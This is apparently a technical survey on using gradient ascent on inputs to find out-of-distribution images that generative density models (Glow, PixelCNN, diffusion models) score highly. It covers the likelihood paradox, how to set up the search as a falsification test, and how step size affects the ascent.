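# Searching for out-of-distribution inputs that a generative model scores highly, by gradient ascent on the input

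## Density models and the inputs they score highly

A density model is a generative model that assigns any input a score, which is a probability density or an estimate or bound of one. Training raises the density at the training examples, and because the total probability stays at one, the density must fall elsewhere. Engineers have therefore often trusted such models to give unfamiliar inputs low scores. A search can test this by holding the trained model fixed and changing an input by gradient ascent, taking repeated small steps in the direction in which the score rises fastest, until the score stops rising. If the final input scores as highly as real data but resembles none of it, the model is a poor filter against such inputs.

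An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if, by a criterion stated in advance, the process behind the training data would not produce it. For a model of animal and vehicle photographs, a picture of a house number is OOD. Most of the research concerns images and treats each one as a point in a space with one coordinate for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 coordinates.

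Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) stress in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density at a single point cannot be interpreted as a probability. Getting a probability requires integrating the density over a region, so a region can have a very high density and almost no probability if it is small enough.

### The model families

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) lists five families of models that supply such scores. A normalising flow, such as the Glow model used in many of the experiments below, is an invertible network that turns an image into a latent vector of the same size, usually with a Gaussian distribution. The image's density is the latent density times the factor by which the network stretches volume around that image. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, puts the pixels in a fixed order, predicts the probability of each pixel's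 value from the pixels before it, and multiplies these probabilities together.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and gives only a lower bound on the density. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. One can compute either a lower bound on its density or the density itself, by solving a differential equation that links noise to images. An energy-based model outputs a number called the energy, which equals the negative logarithm of the density up to a constant that is usually unknown. The constant cancels when one compares two inputs under the same model. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) trains the energy so that the density is normalised. Generative adversarial networks also produce images, but they provide no tractable density.

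### Units

Densities over thousands of coordinates are too large or too small to write down, so researchers use their logarithm, called the log-density or, in many papers, the log-likelihood. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2; one bit is 0.693 nats. Dividing the log-density by the number of coordinates allows comparison between images of different sizes.

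Most papers on images report bits per dimension, which reverses the sign (lower means a higher density) and measures at the scale of whole pixel levels. A pixel value has 256 levels. If software scales pixels to the range from -1 to 1, each level takes up 2/256 of that range, or 2 to the power -7. The probability of one level is roughly the density times that width, which costs 7 bits per coordinate:

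bits per dimension = 7 − (natural log-density per dimension) / 0.693

With pixels scaled from -1 to 1, a log-density of 2.33 nats per dimension converts to 7 − 2.33/0.693, or about 3.6 bits per dimension. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the constant is 8 instead of 7, and the same log-density converts to 4.6 bits, so interpreting a log-density in nats requires knowing the pixel range. As a check on the formula, a uniform density on the range from -1 to 1 equals one half, and its logarithm is -0.693, which gives 8 bits, the size of an uncompressed pixel value.

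Bits per dimension can also fall below zero, because a density has no upper limit, whereas the probability of a pixel level cannot exceed one. A negative value therefore means that the search has found a spike narrower than a single pixel level in at least some directions.

A ranking of inputs by density depends on the coordinates used to represent them, because changing coordinates can shift some scores more than others. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, converted twenty CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and value. The images looked the same, but each one's score shifted by a different amount, from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension.

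### Rejecting inputs of low density

The use of density as a filter goes back at least to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop was concerned with neural networks in industrial use, where inputs that differ significantly from the training data are an important source of error, and he demonstrated a procedure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. As later papers describe it, one trains a density model on the same data as the network, uses the negative log-density of each new input as its novelty score, and does not rely on the network when that score is too high. The rationale is that the network had few examples to learn from where the density is low.

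In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension (fewer bits mean higher density), compared with 3.464 for the CIFAR-10 test images and 3.386 for the training images. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap between the house numbers and the test images is about 3,300 bits, so the density at a typical house number was around 2^3,300 times the density at a typical test photograph.

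The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images did not cause the result. The shift was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Glow trained on FashionMNIST (grey-scale pictures of clothing) likewise scored handwritten digits higher, at 1.833 bits against 2.958 for clothing it had not seen, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way, and so did Glow when trained on CelebA (faces) or ImageNet. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result in the same year.

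The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers does not score CIFAR-10 photographs above house numbers. That model gives unseen house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, and the CIFAR-10 model, which was not trained on house numbers, came within a third of a bit of that figure. Training on CIFAR-10 photographs had therefore taught Glow nearly everything it needs to score house numbers highly.

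### Simple images score highest

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) compared a dozen image sets and found that simpler images tended to score higher. They measured an image's complexity as its size after lossless compression, divided by its number of coordinates. Across the sets, the correlation between this measure and log-density was between -0.90 and -0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between -0.75 and -0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. These ranges cover three compressors and both Glow and the autoregressive PixelCNN++.

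The table gives part of their results for PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the results of using density, and then compressed size alone, to detect OOD images. Each figure is the probability that a random image from the named set scores as more abnormal (lower density or larger compressed size) than a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure near zero means the detector is wrong almost every time.

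| Images scored | Average bits per dimension | Detection by density | Detection by compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single flat colour | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.43 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.83 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.19 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CelebA (faces) | 2.42 | 0.624 | 0.414 |
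| TrafficSign (road signs) | 2.51 | 0.599 | 0.357 |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CIFAR-10 test images averaged 2.21 bits in the same experiment. The absolute figures differ from those for Glow above, but the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is nearly the same, at just over one bit.

In a controlled test, Serrà and colleagues averaged images of random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, enlarging each result to the original size. The log-density under Glow rose at every step as the images went from pure noise to a single flat colour.

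They concluded that compressed size would detect OOD images about as well as the density does. This holds at the extremes of the table but not in the middle, where faces and road signs compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs yet receive a somewhat lower density. The density therefore reflects something about the training data that compressed size does not. Much of the high correlation comes from flat colours at one end of the table and noise at the other. The extremes matter most for a search, and the model trained on animals and vehicles gives its highest scores to nearly blank images.

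### Later work on flows and diffusion models

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, addressed the problem of the extremes by ranking images only within the CIFAR-10 test set. The simplest images still ranked highest. The rank correlation between density and simplicity, measured by compressed JPEG size, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.73 for the autoregressive model iGPT and 0.76 for a diffusion model, although the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet and scored enlarged copies of the CIFAR-10 images. The ranking from DINOv2, a network trained to produce image features, matched almost none of the others on CIFAR-10 but agreed with them on larger ImageNet images.

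Models trained only on the lowest-density tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, which are the busiest and most cluttered, ranked the test images much as the original models had, with correlations of 0.80 or more. When the training set was a single complex image, the correlation with the original ranking was still 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. An untrained iGPT shows no such ranking, but an untrained Glow already shows some of it (0.48), so in flows part of the effect comes from the architecture. Removing simple images from the training set is therefore unlikely to stop such images from scoring highest.

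Diffusion models show the same pattern. Dauncey and colleagues reproduced the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result with one, though they scored inputs by the log-density of a single denoising step. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports the same failure for a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) blurred photographs of faces to different degrees and found that blurring always raised the density, with more blur raising it further. Over 1,344 such images, smaller PNG files went with higher density, and the strength of the correlation was 97 per cent. Six in seven of those images were blurred copies, which widens the range of values and inflates the correlation but does not cast doubt on its direction.

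Why it happens is still open. Nalisnick and colleagues offered an explanation from variance. Around a central image, the expected difference in log-density between an OOD set q and the training distribution p is approximately

½ Tr[ H (Σq − Σp) ]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at that image and the two Σ are the covariance matrices of the data. Near a peak H is negative, so a set that clusters more tightly around the same centre scores higher, and the pixels of SVHN do vary less than those of CIFAR-10.

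Lu and colleagues tested the variance account by adding faint noise to the house numbers. Pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10, yet Glow now scored the house numbers below the CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the shift it reports fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, about 1.6 pixel levels. By the standard formula for the entropy of a Gaussian, noise of that size adds roughly 2.75 bits of unpredictable information per coordinate, and no model can average fewer bits than that on the noisy images. Nalisnick and colleagues had reported 2.389 bits per coordinate for the clean images. The variance account therefore fails for ordinary Glow, but the experiment did not test the flows it was derived for, which stretch volume equally everywhere.

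Other researchers have recently attributed the problem to the use of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted a diffusion model to image features from a pre-trained encoder, and its density detected OOD inputs about as well as the best existing methods. They conclude that likelihood fails on images because of properties of image space, not because it is inherently flawed. The problem persists for flows on raw pixels, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still starts from the same two data sets.

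*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that density is the optimal detector if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. The best possible test compares an input's density among normal inputs with its density among abnormal ones, and if the second is the same everywhere, only the first matters. But images drawn uniformly from pixel space are noise, which the models in the table already detect without error. The theorem concerns average performance against this noise, not the worst case that a search looks for.

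### Why samples do not show the highest densities

In high dimensions, generating a few thousand samples and picking those with the best scores fails to find the images a model scores highest, and the Gaussian distribution illustrates why.

The usual latent distribution of a flow for small colour images is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The log-density at a point is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin. Each coordinate of a sample adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so samples lie at a radius close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The log-density at the origin is therefore about 3,072 / 2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, or 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) per dimension.

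The density is highest at the origin, but samples almost never fall near it. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, and the log-density at the origin is about 39 standard deviations above their average. The chance that a sample falls within half the usual radius is below e^-977 (a Chernoff bound). This is because the volume of a thin shell grows with the 3,071st power of its radius, so there is almost no volume near the origin.

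Samples fall in a region called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, define it using the entropy, which is the average negative log-density over samples. A point belongs to the typical set if its own negative log-density is within a small tolerance of that average. For the Gaussian, this set is a thin shell at radius 55.4. They illustrate the idea with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image, which has the highest density even though no sample resembles it. Similarly, a completely black image had the highest density of all the inputs they tried on their FashionMNIST model, but they never saw the model generate one.

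The Gaussian is only an analogy for what happens in a trained network. Choi and colleagues measured where Glow places images in its latent space and found average radii between 42 and 54, below the theoretical value of 55.4. In the Glow model that Lu and colleagues studied, the ranking of images by density followed the volume-stretching term almost exactly (a rank correlation of 0.9975) and the Gaussian term much less closely (0.588). The Gaussian calculation therefore explains how the highest densities can go unseen, but does little to identify which images have them.

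An image model can generate convincing samples and still assign far higher density to some blank or nearly blank images, because low-complexity images occupy so little volume. Dauncey and colleagues showed that all of MNIST fits inside a set of low-complexity images that takes up only 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images of that size. If a model gave this set one millionth of its probability, the average density inside would be 10¹¹⁰, compared with 1 for a model that spread its probability evenly. Yet ten thousand samples would have a 99% chance of including no image from the set.

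Such a score is not necessarily an error of the model, since even a perfectly estimated density can peak away from its own samples. Samples are therefore a poor guide to what a model scores highest. Karczewski and colleagues found that diffusion models assign some images far higher density than any image their ordinary samplers return in practice. Finding such images requires a procedure designed to increase density.

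## Turning the question into a search problem

Testing whether a density model is a safe filter starts with a claim that a single input could refute. The claim takes this form:

for every input x in S: if x is OOD by criterion A, then log p(x) ≤ t

The search set S contains the inputs that the search may visit. The rule A determines which of them are OOD, and an input counts as highly scored if its log-density is above the threshold t. A counterexample is a highly scored input in S that is OOD by A. One counterexample refutes the claim, provided that someone has verified its score and OOD status.

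We can write the same task as an optimisation problem: maximise log p(x) over the inputs in S that meet criterion A. The claim is true if that maximum is at most t. A search returns the highest-scoring input it has visited, and that input's score is a lower bound on the maximum. If the score is above t, the claim is false; otherwise, the claim remains undecided.

The need to state S, A and t in advance is familiar from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who claims that a system is robust to specify a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, they argue, the claim is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. Here A and t define the goal, and S defines the capabilities, so a high-scoring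 input outside S does not refute the claim being tested. The tester has complete knowledge, because gradient ascent requires access to the model.

Enlarging S, widening A or lowering t makes the claim stronger, because more inputs could refute it. A counterexample to one version of the claim also refutes every stronger version. It may not refute a weaker one, so a counterexample that scores close to t doesn't show whether the claim holds at a slightly higher threshold.

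### Why scoring existing data is not enough

Scoring existing data can refute such a claim without any search. If S contains all valid images, house numbers count as OOD under A, and t is the average score of CIFAR-10 test images, the SVHN results of 2018 already refute the claim for Glow. But if a data set contains no counterexample, this rules out counterexamples only among the images in that set. SVHN has about 99,000 images in its training and test sets, out of about 10^7,398 possible colour images of that size.

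Random testing is also likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A search has a better chance because it uses the gradient to move towards failures.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports that detection by density became almost perfect when noise of strength above about 0.01 perturbed the images. The evaluation covered only the images in its data sets, so someone might still construct an OOD image that keeps a high score after the noise.

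Serrà and colleagues had found that complex images tend to score low, but Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE* that a trend across collected images does not rule out a complex image with a high score. They therefore ran six searches on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They called the approach "adversarial verification", by which they meant trying to break a hypothesis rather than prove it.

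Engineers who test cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines call this falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from two other tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A counterexample to a density claim shows that a failure exists, but not how often one would occur in use. Estimating that frequency requires a separate model of the inputs the system will receive. The density model cannot serve this purpose, because the test has put its densities in doubt.

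### What the test is for

One purpose of the search is to test a hypothesis about densities, for example that no complex image scores highly. A single verified exception disproves it, however unlikely people are to encounter that image in practice.

Another purpose is to stress-test an OOD detector, where what matters is whether an abnormal input can get through. *RODEO* (2025), a paper on detectors that withstand attack, uses one formula for both kinds of error. If O(x) is the outlier score, which is higher for more abnormal inputs, each step is

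x ← x + α · sign( ∇ₓ [ y · O(x) ] )

where α is the step size, ∇ₓ denotes the gradient with respect to the input, and y is 1 for a normal input and -1 for an outlier. With y = 1 the attack makes a normal input look abnormal. Only the attack with y = -1 bears on the claim above, and if O is the negative log-density, it is gradient ascent on the log-density.

The search must target the score that the detector uses. *HALO* (2025), another paper on robust detection, gives pseudocode for attacking detectors that depend on how evenly a classifier spreads its output across classes, by making that output more or less even. This is not the best attack on a detector that uses the relative Mahalanobis distance, a measure of distance between image features, but it still cut that detector's performance substantially. Because the attack succeeded, *HALO* reasonably did not try one designed for that score.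 If it had failed, however, that would have been no evidence that the detector was robust.

The search can also show which images a model scores as familiar. Gradient ascent on a density leads to its modes, and adding suitable noise at each step turns it into Langevin sampling, which draws samples from the density. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that some well-known pictures of what a classifier responds to come from the same kind of ascent on the classifier's output. Many of these methods also add a preference for natural-looking images, which makes the pictures clearer but biases them. A search on a density model should leave out this preference, since it can hide the unnatural images the search is meant to find.

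### Choosing the threshold

A natural choice for t is a quantile of the log-densities of held-out images, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Training images are unsuitable because the model usually scores them higher than held-out images, as Glow did on CIFAR-10.

The right quantile for t depends on the purpose. If a detector rejects the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of normal inputs, t should be the 5th percentile, because the detector accepts every OOD input that scores above it. The median is suitable for testing whether an OOD image can score as highly as ordinary data. A counterexample above the 99th percentile is more striking, but with 1,000 held-out images that percentile depends on only the top ten scores.

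In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) tried a range of thresholds on a set of valid images and a set of invalid ones, and kept the threshold with the highest F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). A VAE trained on handwritten digits, with clothing as the invalid set, reached an F-measure of 0.99, and one trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the invalid set, reached 0.94. This method balances the two kinds of error, but the threshold depends on which invalid images the tester picks. Dola and colleagues avoided training on CIFAR-10 because such a model can score house numbers higher than CIFAR-10 images, which makes it hard to set a threshold. A quantile of held-out scores needs no invalid images, so it suits a search that may end at inputs unlike those in any existing data set.

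Some detectors also reject scores that are too high. For example, the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues compares an input's log-density with the empirical distribution of the model's log-densities. A search against such a detector should aim for the accepted range instead of the highest possible score.

### Defining out-of-distribution

Criterion A must not depend on the density under test. Dola and colleagues used density for the opposite purpose, to keep inputs valid, but their work shows why. They generated test images for classifiers by gradient ascent, added the VAE's density to the objective, and accepted only images whose density was above the VAE's threshold. When they then measured validity with the same VAE, every generated image counted as valid. This follows from the design and would hold even if the VAE scored some meaningless images highly.

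A criterion based on content, such as "a person would not call this an animal or a vehicle", is close to what most users of a filter care about. It requires human judges or a separate classifier, and a person's judgement has no gradient. A criterion based on complexity is easier to apply, because anyone can compress the image and compare the compressed size with a fixed limit. But many complex images are ordinary photographs, so it is better suited to testing a hypothesis about complexity than to deciding whether a filter is safe.

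File size has no useful gradient either, since it changes in jumps. Arvinte and colleagues replaced it with a smooth stand-in based on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Their search starts from an image x and looks for the change δ that maximises

log p(x + δ) + λ · ‖ DCT_high(x + δ) ‖²

where the second term is the energy in the high frequencies and λ is its weight. (The paper prints the term with x alone, which would make it constant during the search.) For one image, raising λ from 0.1 to 3 increased the compressed size of the result from 0.794 to 0.857 bytes per coordinate, so the stand-in did push the search towards complex images.

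A stand-in only guides the search, so results must still be checked against the original criterion. For example, a chequerboard with one-pixel squares consists almost entirely of high frequencies but compresses to a very small file, so a search could satisfy the DCT term with a simple image.

Distance to a chosen OOD image can be another stand-in. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, picked targets from data sets on which a generative adversarial network had not trained, and searched for latent vectors that made the network produce something close to them. These networks provide no density, so the paper required instead that each latent vector pass a statistical test for ordinary latent vectors. The quantity to minimise was

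distance(target, G(z)) + ρ(z)

where G(z) is the image that the network produces from the latent vector z, and ρ(z) penalises differences between the moments of z (its mean, variance and so on) and those of an ordinary latent vector. The paper's update formula has a plus sign before the gradient, but minimising the loss requires a minus sign.

In 17 of 18 settings, every latent vector found passed the statistical test, and in the remaining setting 99% did. Larger latent spaces gave closer matches. For CIFAR-10 networks with a Gaussian latent distribution, the mean squared error fell from 0.0106 with 100 latent dimensions to 0.0037 with 512. With a density model, one can maximise the log-density minus a multiple of the distance to a clearly OOD target image, which keeps the search near that image.

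### Choosing the search set

Arvinte and colleagues used four search sets, with pixels scaled from -1 to 1. The limits in the table apply to each coordinate separately.

| Search set | Centre | Largest change per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| All valid pixels | Uniform grey | 1 (the whole pixel range) |
| Random region | A noise image | 0.16, or about 20 pixel levels |
| Near a real image | A CIFAR-10 test image | 0.06, or about 8 pixel levels |
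| Latent ball | The latent code of an image | 0.16 in latent units |

Searching over all valid pixel values tests the strongest claim, since it excludes no image. But nearly blank images are known to score highly, and gradient ascent with no other constraint is likely to find one. Such an image is enough to refute a claim about content. If the claim concerns complex images, the objective also needs a term that steers the search away from nearly blank ones.

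Restricting the search to a small ball around a known OOD image makes criterion A easier to satisfy. Choi and colleagues assume that an OOD image stays OOD if the change to it is small enough. Under that assumption, only the score needs checking. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, started from images of uniform noise and let each pixel change by up to 8 levels out of 256. A change that small can bring only about one pixel in fifteen to mid-grey, so the result is still noise.

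A larger radius or fainter noise can make that assumption false. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 around grey, a change of up to 0.16 can turn 58 per cent of the coordinates exactly grey. Arvinte and colleagues describe the noise in their random regions as N(0, 0.2). If 0.2 is the variance, as is usual in this notation, the share falls to 28 per cent. Either way, a search can remove much of the noise without leaving the region, so the tester must check criterion A again at the end.

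If the search is restricted to a small ball around a real photograph, with changes of up to 8 pixel levels, the subject stays recognisable. A high-scoring result is therefore not OOD by content, but it could still be a counterexample under a criterion based on complexity.

A small region also covers very little of the space of valid images. For 32 by 32 colour images, which have 3,072 values each, a region that spans 0.16 of each value's range occupies 0.16^3,072 of the space, or about 10^-2,445. Searching that region tests a claim only about the images in it, so extending the claim to all images requires a separate argument.

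A latent ball limits how much the search can change an image's latent code, rather than its pixels. Arvinte and colleagues chose it because codes near that of a real image keep a high density under the latent distribution. It allows large, coordinated changes to the decoded image that a small pixel ball excludes, so the image's OOD status may change during the search.

The definition of S should also state whether pixels may take any value in the range or only the 256 levels of a stored image. Gradient ascent needs continuous values, but rounding the result to 256 levels may move it off a narrow spike in the density.

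### Choosing where to start

A log-density can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent usually climbs only one of them, depending on where it starts. *Stochastic Local Search*, a paper on engineering systems, notes that most falsification techniques are often ineffective when the function they optimise is nonconvex or discontinuous. The simplest remedy is to run the ascent from many starting points.

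It helps to vary the kind of starting image as well as the random seed. Flat colours such as uniform grey lie near regions where the model is known to assign high density. Noise images start the search far from the data, while images from other data sets are already OOD and may need only a small increase in score. Decoding random latent codes gives starting images that resemble the model's own samples.

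Experiments on image classifiers show how much repetition can matter. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) ran attacks with up to eight settings and five repetitions of 1,000 steps each. Using one setting instead of eight reduced the attacks' performance by only 4 per cent, but also cutting the repetitions from five to one reduced it by about 15 to 19 per cent. *RODEO* used ten random restarts of 1,000 steps against its detectors. These numbers don't carry over directly to density models, whose peaks may be fewer or harder to reach.

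### The ascent algorithms

The simplest method takes one step of fixed size in each coordinate, following the sign of the gradient g = ∇ₓ log p(x):

x ← x + α · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient. Choi and colleagues note that one such attack can reach extremely high likelihoods, and that reversing it can lower a real image's score without visibly changing the image. But a single step cannot follow a curved path, so failing to find a high-scoring out-of-distribution input this way is only weak evidence that none exists.

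Projected gradient ascent repeats the step and returns to the search set after each one:

x ← Proj_S( x + α · sign(g) )

Proj_S replaces a point outside S with the nearest point in S. When S limits each coordinate separately, this means clipping each coordinate to its allowed range. Pope and colleagues adapted their search from the standard attack on classifiers by replacing the classification loss with the log-likelihood. The search can also use g instead of its sign, which makes the steps larger where the density is steeper.

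Adam, an optimiser that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, adapts the step in each coordinate to recent gradients. At step k it computes

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

x ← Proj_S( x + α · m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸) )

where m and v start at zero, m̂ = m / (1 − 0.9^k) and v̂ = v / (1 − 0.999^k). The average m smooths out changes of direction, and dividing by √v̂ keeps the step near α whether the gradient is large or small. The first step is almost exactly a signed-gradient step.

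Arvinte and colleagues used Adam with a step size of α = 0.003 and at most 500 steps in most of their searches. A step of that size is about 0.4 of a pixel level. A pixel that moves steadily from grey therefore needs about 333 of the 500 steps to reach black or white, but only about 20 to reach the edge of a ball of radius 0.06.

The following pseudocode uses projected signed-gradient ascent, with a(x) as the stand-in for criterion A and λ as its weight:

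```
for each starting point x:
    x = project(x, S)
    for k = 0, 1, ..., K:
        record log p(x), a(x) and the step size
        if log p(x) > t and x meets A:
            save x as a candidate and end this run
        g = gradient of [ log p(x) + λ·a(x) ] with respect to x
        x = project(x + α·sign(g), S)
    save the best point and the last point of this run
```

If A requires a human judge, the program can save every point above the threshold for later inspection.

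Ready-made attacks need adapting for density models. Many researchers test classifiers with AutoAttack, a collection of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, used it on 1,024 images. *RODEO* could not adapt one of AutoAttack's loss functions to outlier detection because the function requires a model with at least three outputs. The same problem arises with a density model, which returns a single score. Carlini and colleagues also warn that running existing attacks with default settings is not a sufficient test.

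### How the step size can mislead

A two-dimensional Gaussian shows how an exact gradient can still produce a poor search. Suppose that x has variance 1, y has variance 0.01, and the peak is at the origin. Up to a constant,

log p(x, y) = −x²/2 − 50y²

The gradient is (−x, −100y), so plain gradient ascent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 100η at every step. The table shows two runs from (1, 0.1), which is one standard deviation from the peak in each coordinate. Log-densities are in nats relative to the peak.

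| Step | Position with η = 0.01 | Log-density | Position with η = 0.03 | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.1) | -1.00 | (1, 0.1) | -1.00 |
| 1 | (0.990, 0) | -0.49 | (0.970, -0.2) | -2.47 |
| 2 | (0.980, 0) | -0.48 | (0.941, 0.4) | -8.44 |
| 3 | (0.970, 0) | -0.47 | (0.913, -0.8) | -32.42 |
| 10 | (0.904, 0) | -0.41 | (0.737, 102.4) | -524,288 |

With a step size of 0.01, the first step corrects the narrow coordinate completely, but the wide one shrinks by only 1 per cent per step, so it takes 459 steps to reach a hundredth of its starting value. The score jumps once and then rises so slowly that the run appears to have finished. With a step size of 0.03, the narrow coordinate doubles and changes sign at every step, and the score falls rapidly.

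The narrow direction limits the step size because the density changes fastest along it. Pope and colleagues prove that, starting from the peak of a Gaussian, the small change that lowers the log-density most is along the direction of least variance. Here, moving 0.1 from the peak along y lowers the log-density by 0.5 nats, compared with 0.005 along x. Plain ascent converges only if η is below 0.02, which is twice the smallest variance. The best fixed step size is 2/101, or about 0.0198, and even then each coordinate shrinks by only 2 per cent a step.

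Clipping can make a diverging run look like a stalled one. If we clip both coordinates to the range from -1 to 1, the run with η = 0.03 reaches y = 1 at the fourth step and then alternates between 1 and -1. Its score settles near -50, so a plot of only the later steps would suggest convergence, even though the score is far below its starting value. In an image search, the warning signs are a final score below the initial one and pixels that jump between their limits.

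Signed steps avoid this divergence because their size does not grow with the gradient. With α = 0.01, they reach the peak from (1, 0.1) in 100 steps. But they work this well only because the narrow direction lines up with a coordinate. If the Gaussian is turned by 45 degrees and the search starts at (0.71, 0.70), the point is about 0.7 from the peak after 21 steps. From then on, one coordinate rises by 0.01 while the other falls by 0.01, then the reverse, without end, and the score stays 0.25 nats below the peak. Reducing the step size to 0.001 brings the search at least ten times closer. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, so the narrow directions of an image density are unlikely to line up with single pixels.

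A flat score curve is therefore weak evidence of a maximum, and divergence alone does not show that the gradient is faulty. Arvinte and colleagues found that some of their random-region searches diverged, and read this as a sign of gradient masking, where better inputs exist but the computed gradient is useless for finding them. The step size could also have caused the divergence, although they used Adam, whose steps behave differently from those in the table. Rerunning from the same start with a smaller step helps separate the two explanations.

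*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the best step size and the number of steps needed differ substantially between attacks and between the systems under attack. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, changing the step size of one standard attack by a factor of ten cut its performance by almost half. A sensible search tries several step sizes, each ten times smaller than the last, and halves the step whenever the score falls.

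### When to stop and what to record

If the aim is to refute the claim, a run can stop at the first point that meets criterion A and exceeds the threshold. Dola and colleagues stopped each run at its first success or after 30 steps. If the aim is to learn how high the scores go or what the best images look like, the run should continue until it converges. The gradient may not be zero at that point, because the best input in S may lie on the boundary of S, with the density still rising outside. A better measure of convergence is the distance between x and Proj_S(x + g), where g is the gradient of the whole objective, including any penalty term. For a box-shaped S, this distance is zero when no small move within S raises the objective to first order.

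A step limit is still necessary. Arvinte and colleagues' searches near real images settled after about 400 steps, but their searches over all valid pixels and in latent space levelled off without fully converging. They used a fast approximation of the log-density for the gradient ascent and a slower, more accurate method for the final scores. When the two methods give different values, a run should pass the threshold by some margin before it stops.

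A verified counterexample refutes the claim however many starts and settings the tester tried first. This differs from a statistical test, where repeated attempts make a chance success more likely. Changing A or t after seeing the results weakens a counterexample, because almost any high-scoring image is OOD by some rule. The tester should therefore write down S, A and t, along with the exact model file and pixel scaling, before the first run.

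The record of each run should include the starting point and random seed, the optimiser and its settings, the score at every step, and the final image at full numerical precision. It should also give the value of criterion A, the share of pixels at their limits, and the convergence measure. Unsuccessful runs need the same detail so someone else can tell a search that reached a low peak from one whose step size was wrong.

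## Computing the log-density and its gradient

Each step of the ascent requires the log-density log p(x) and its gradient with respect to x. Back-propagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes this gradient by passing derivatives backwards through the model's layers to the input pixels. The amount of computation this takes and the accuracy of the log-density depend on the model family.

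A computed log-density is accurate if it matches the density that the trained model defines. The search is meant to find where the model has learned the wrong density for the data. But if the software miscalculates the model's density, the search can find inputs that score highly only because of the miscalculation, and those inputs are not evidence against the model.

### Normalising flows

A flow F turns an image x into a latent vector F(x), and its log-density is

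log p(x) = log p_Z( F(x) ) + log | det J(x) |

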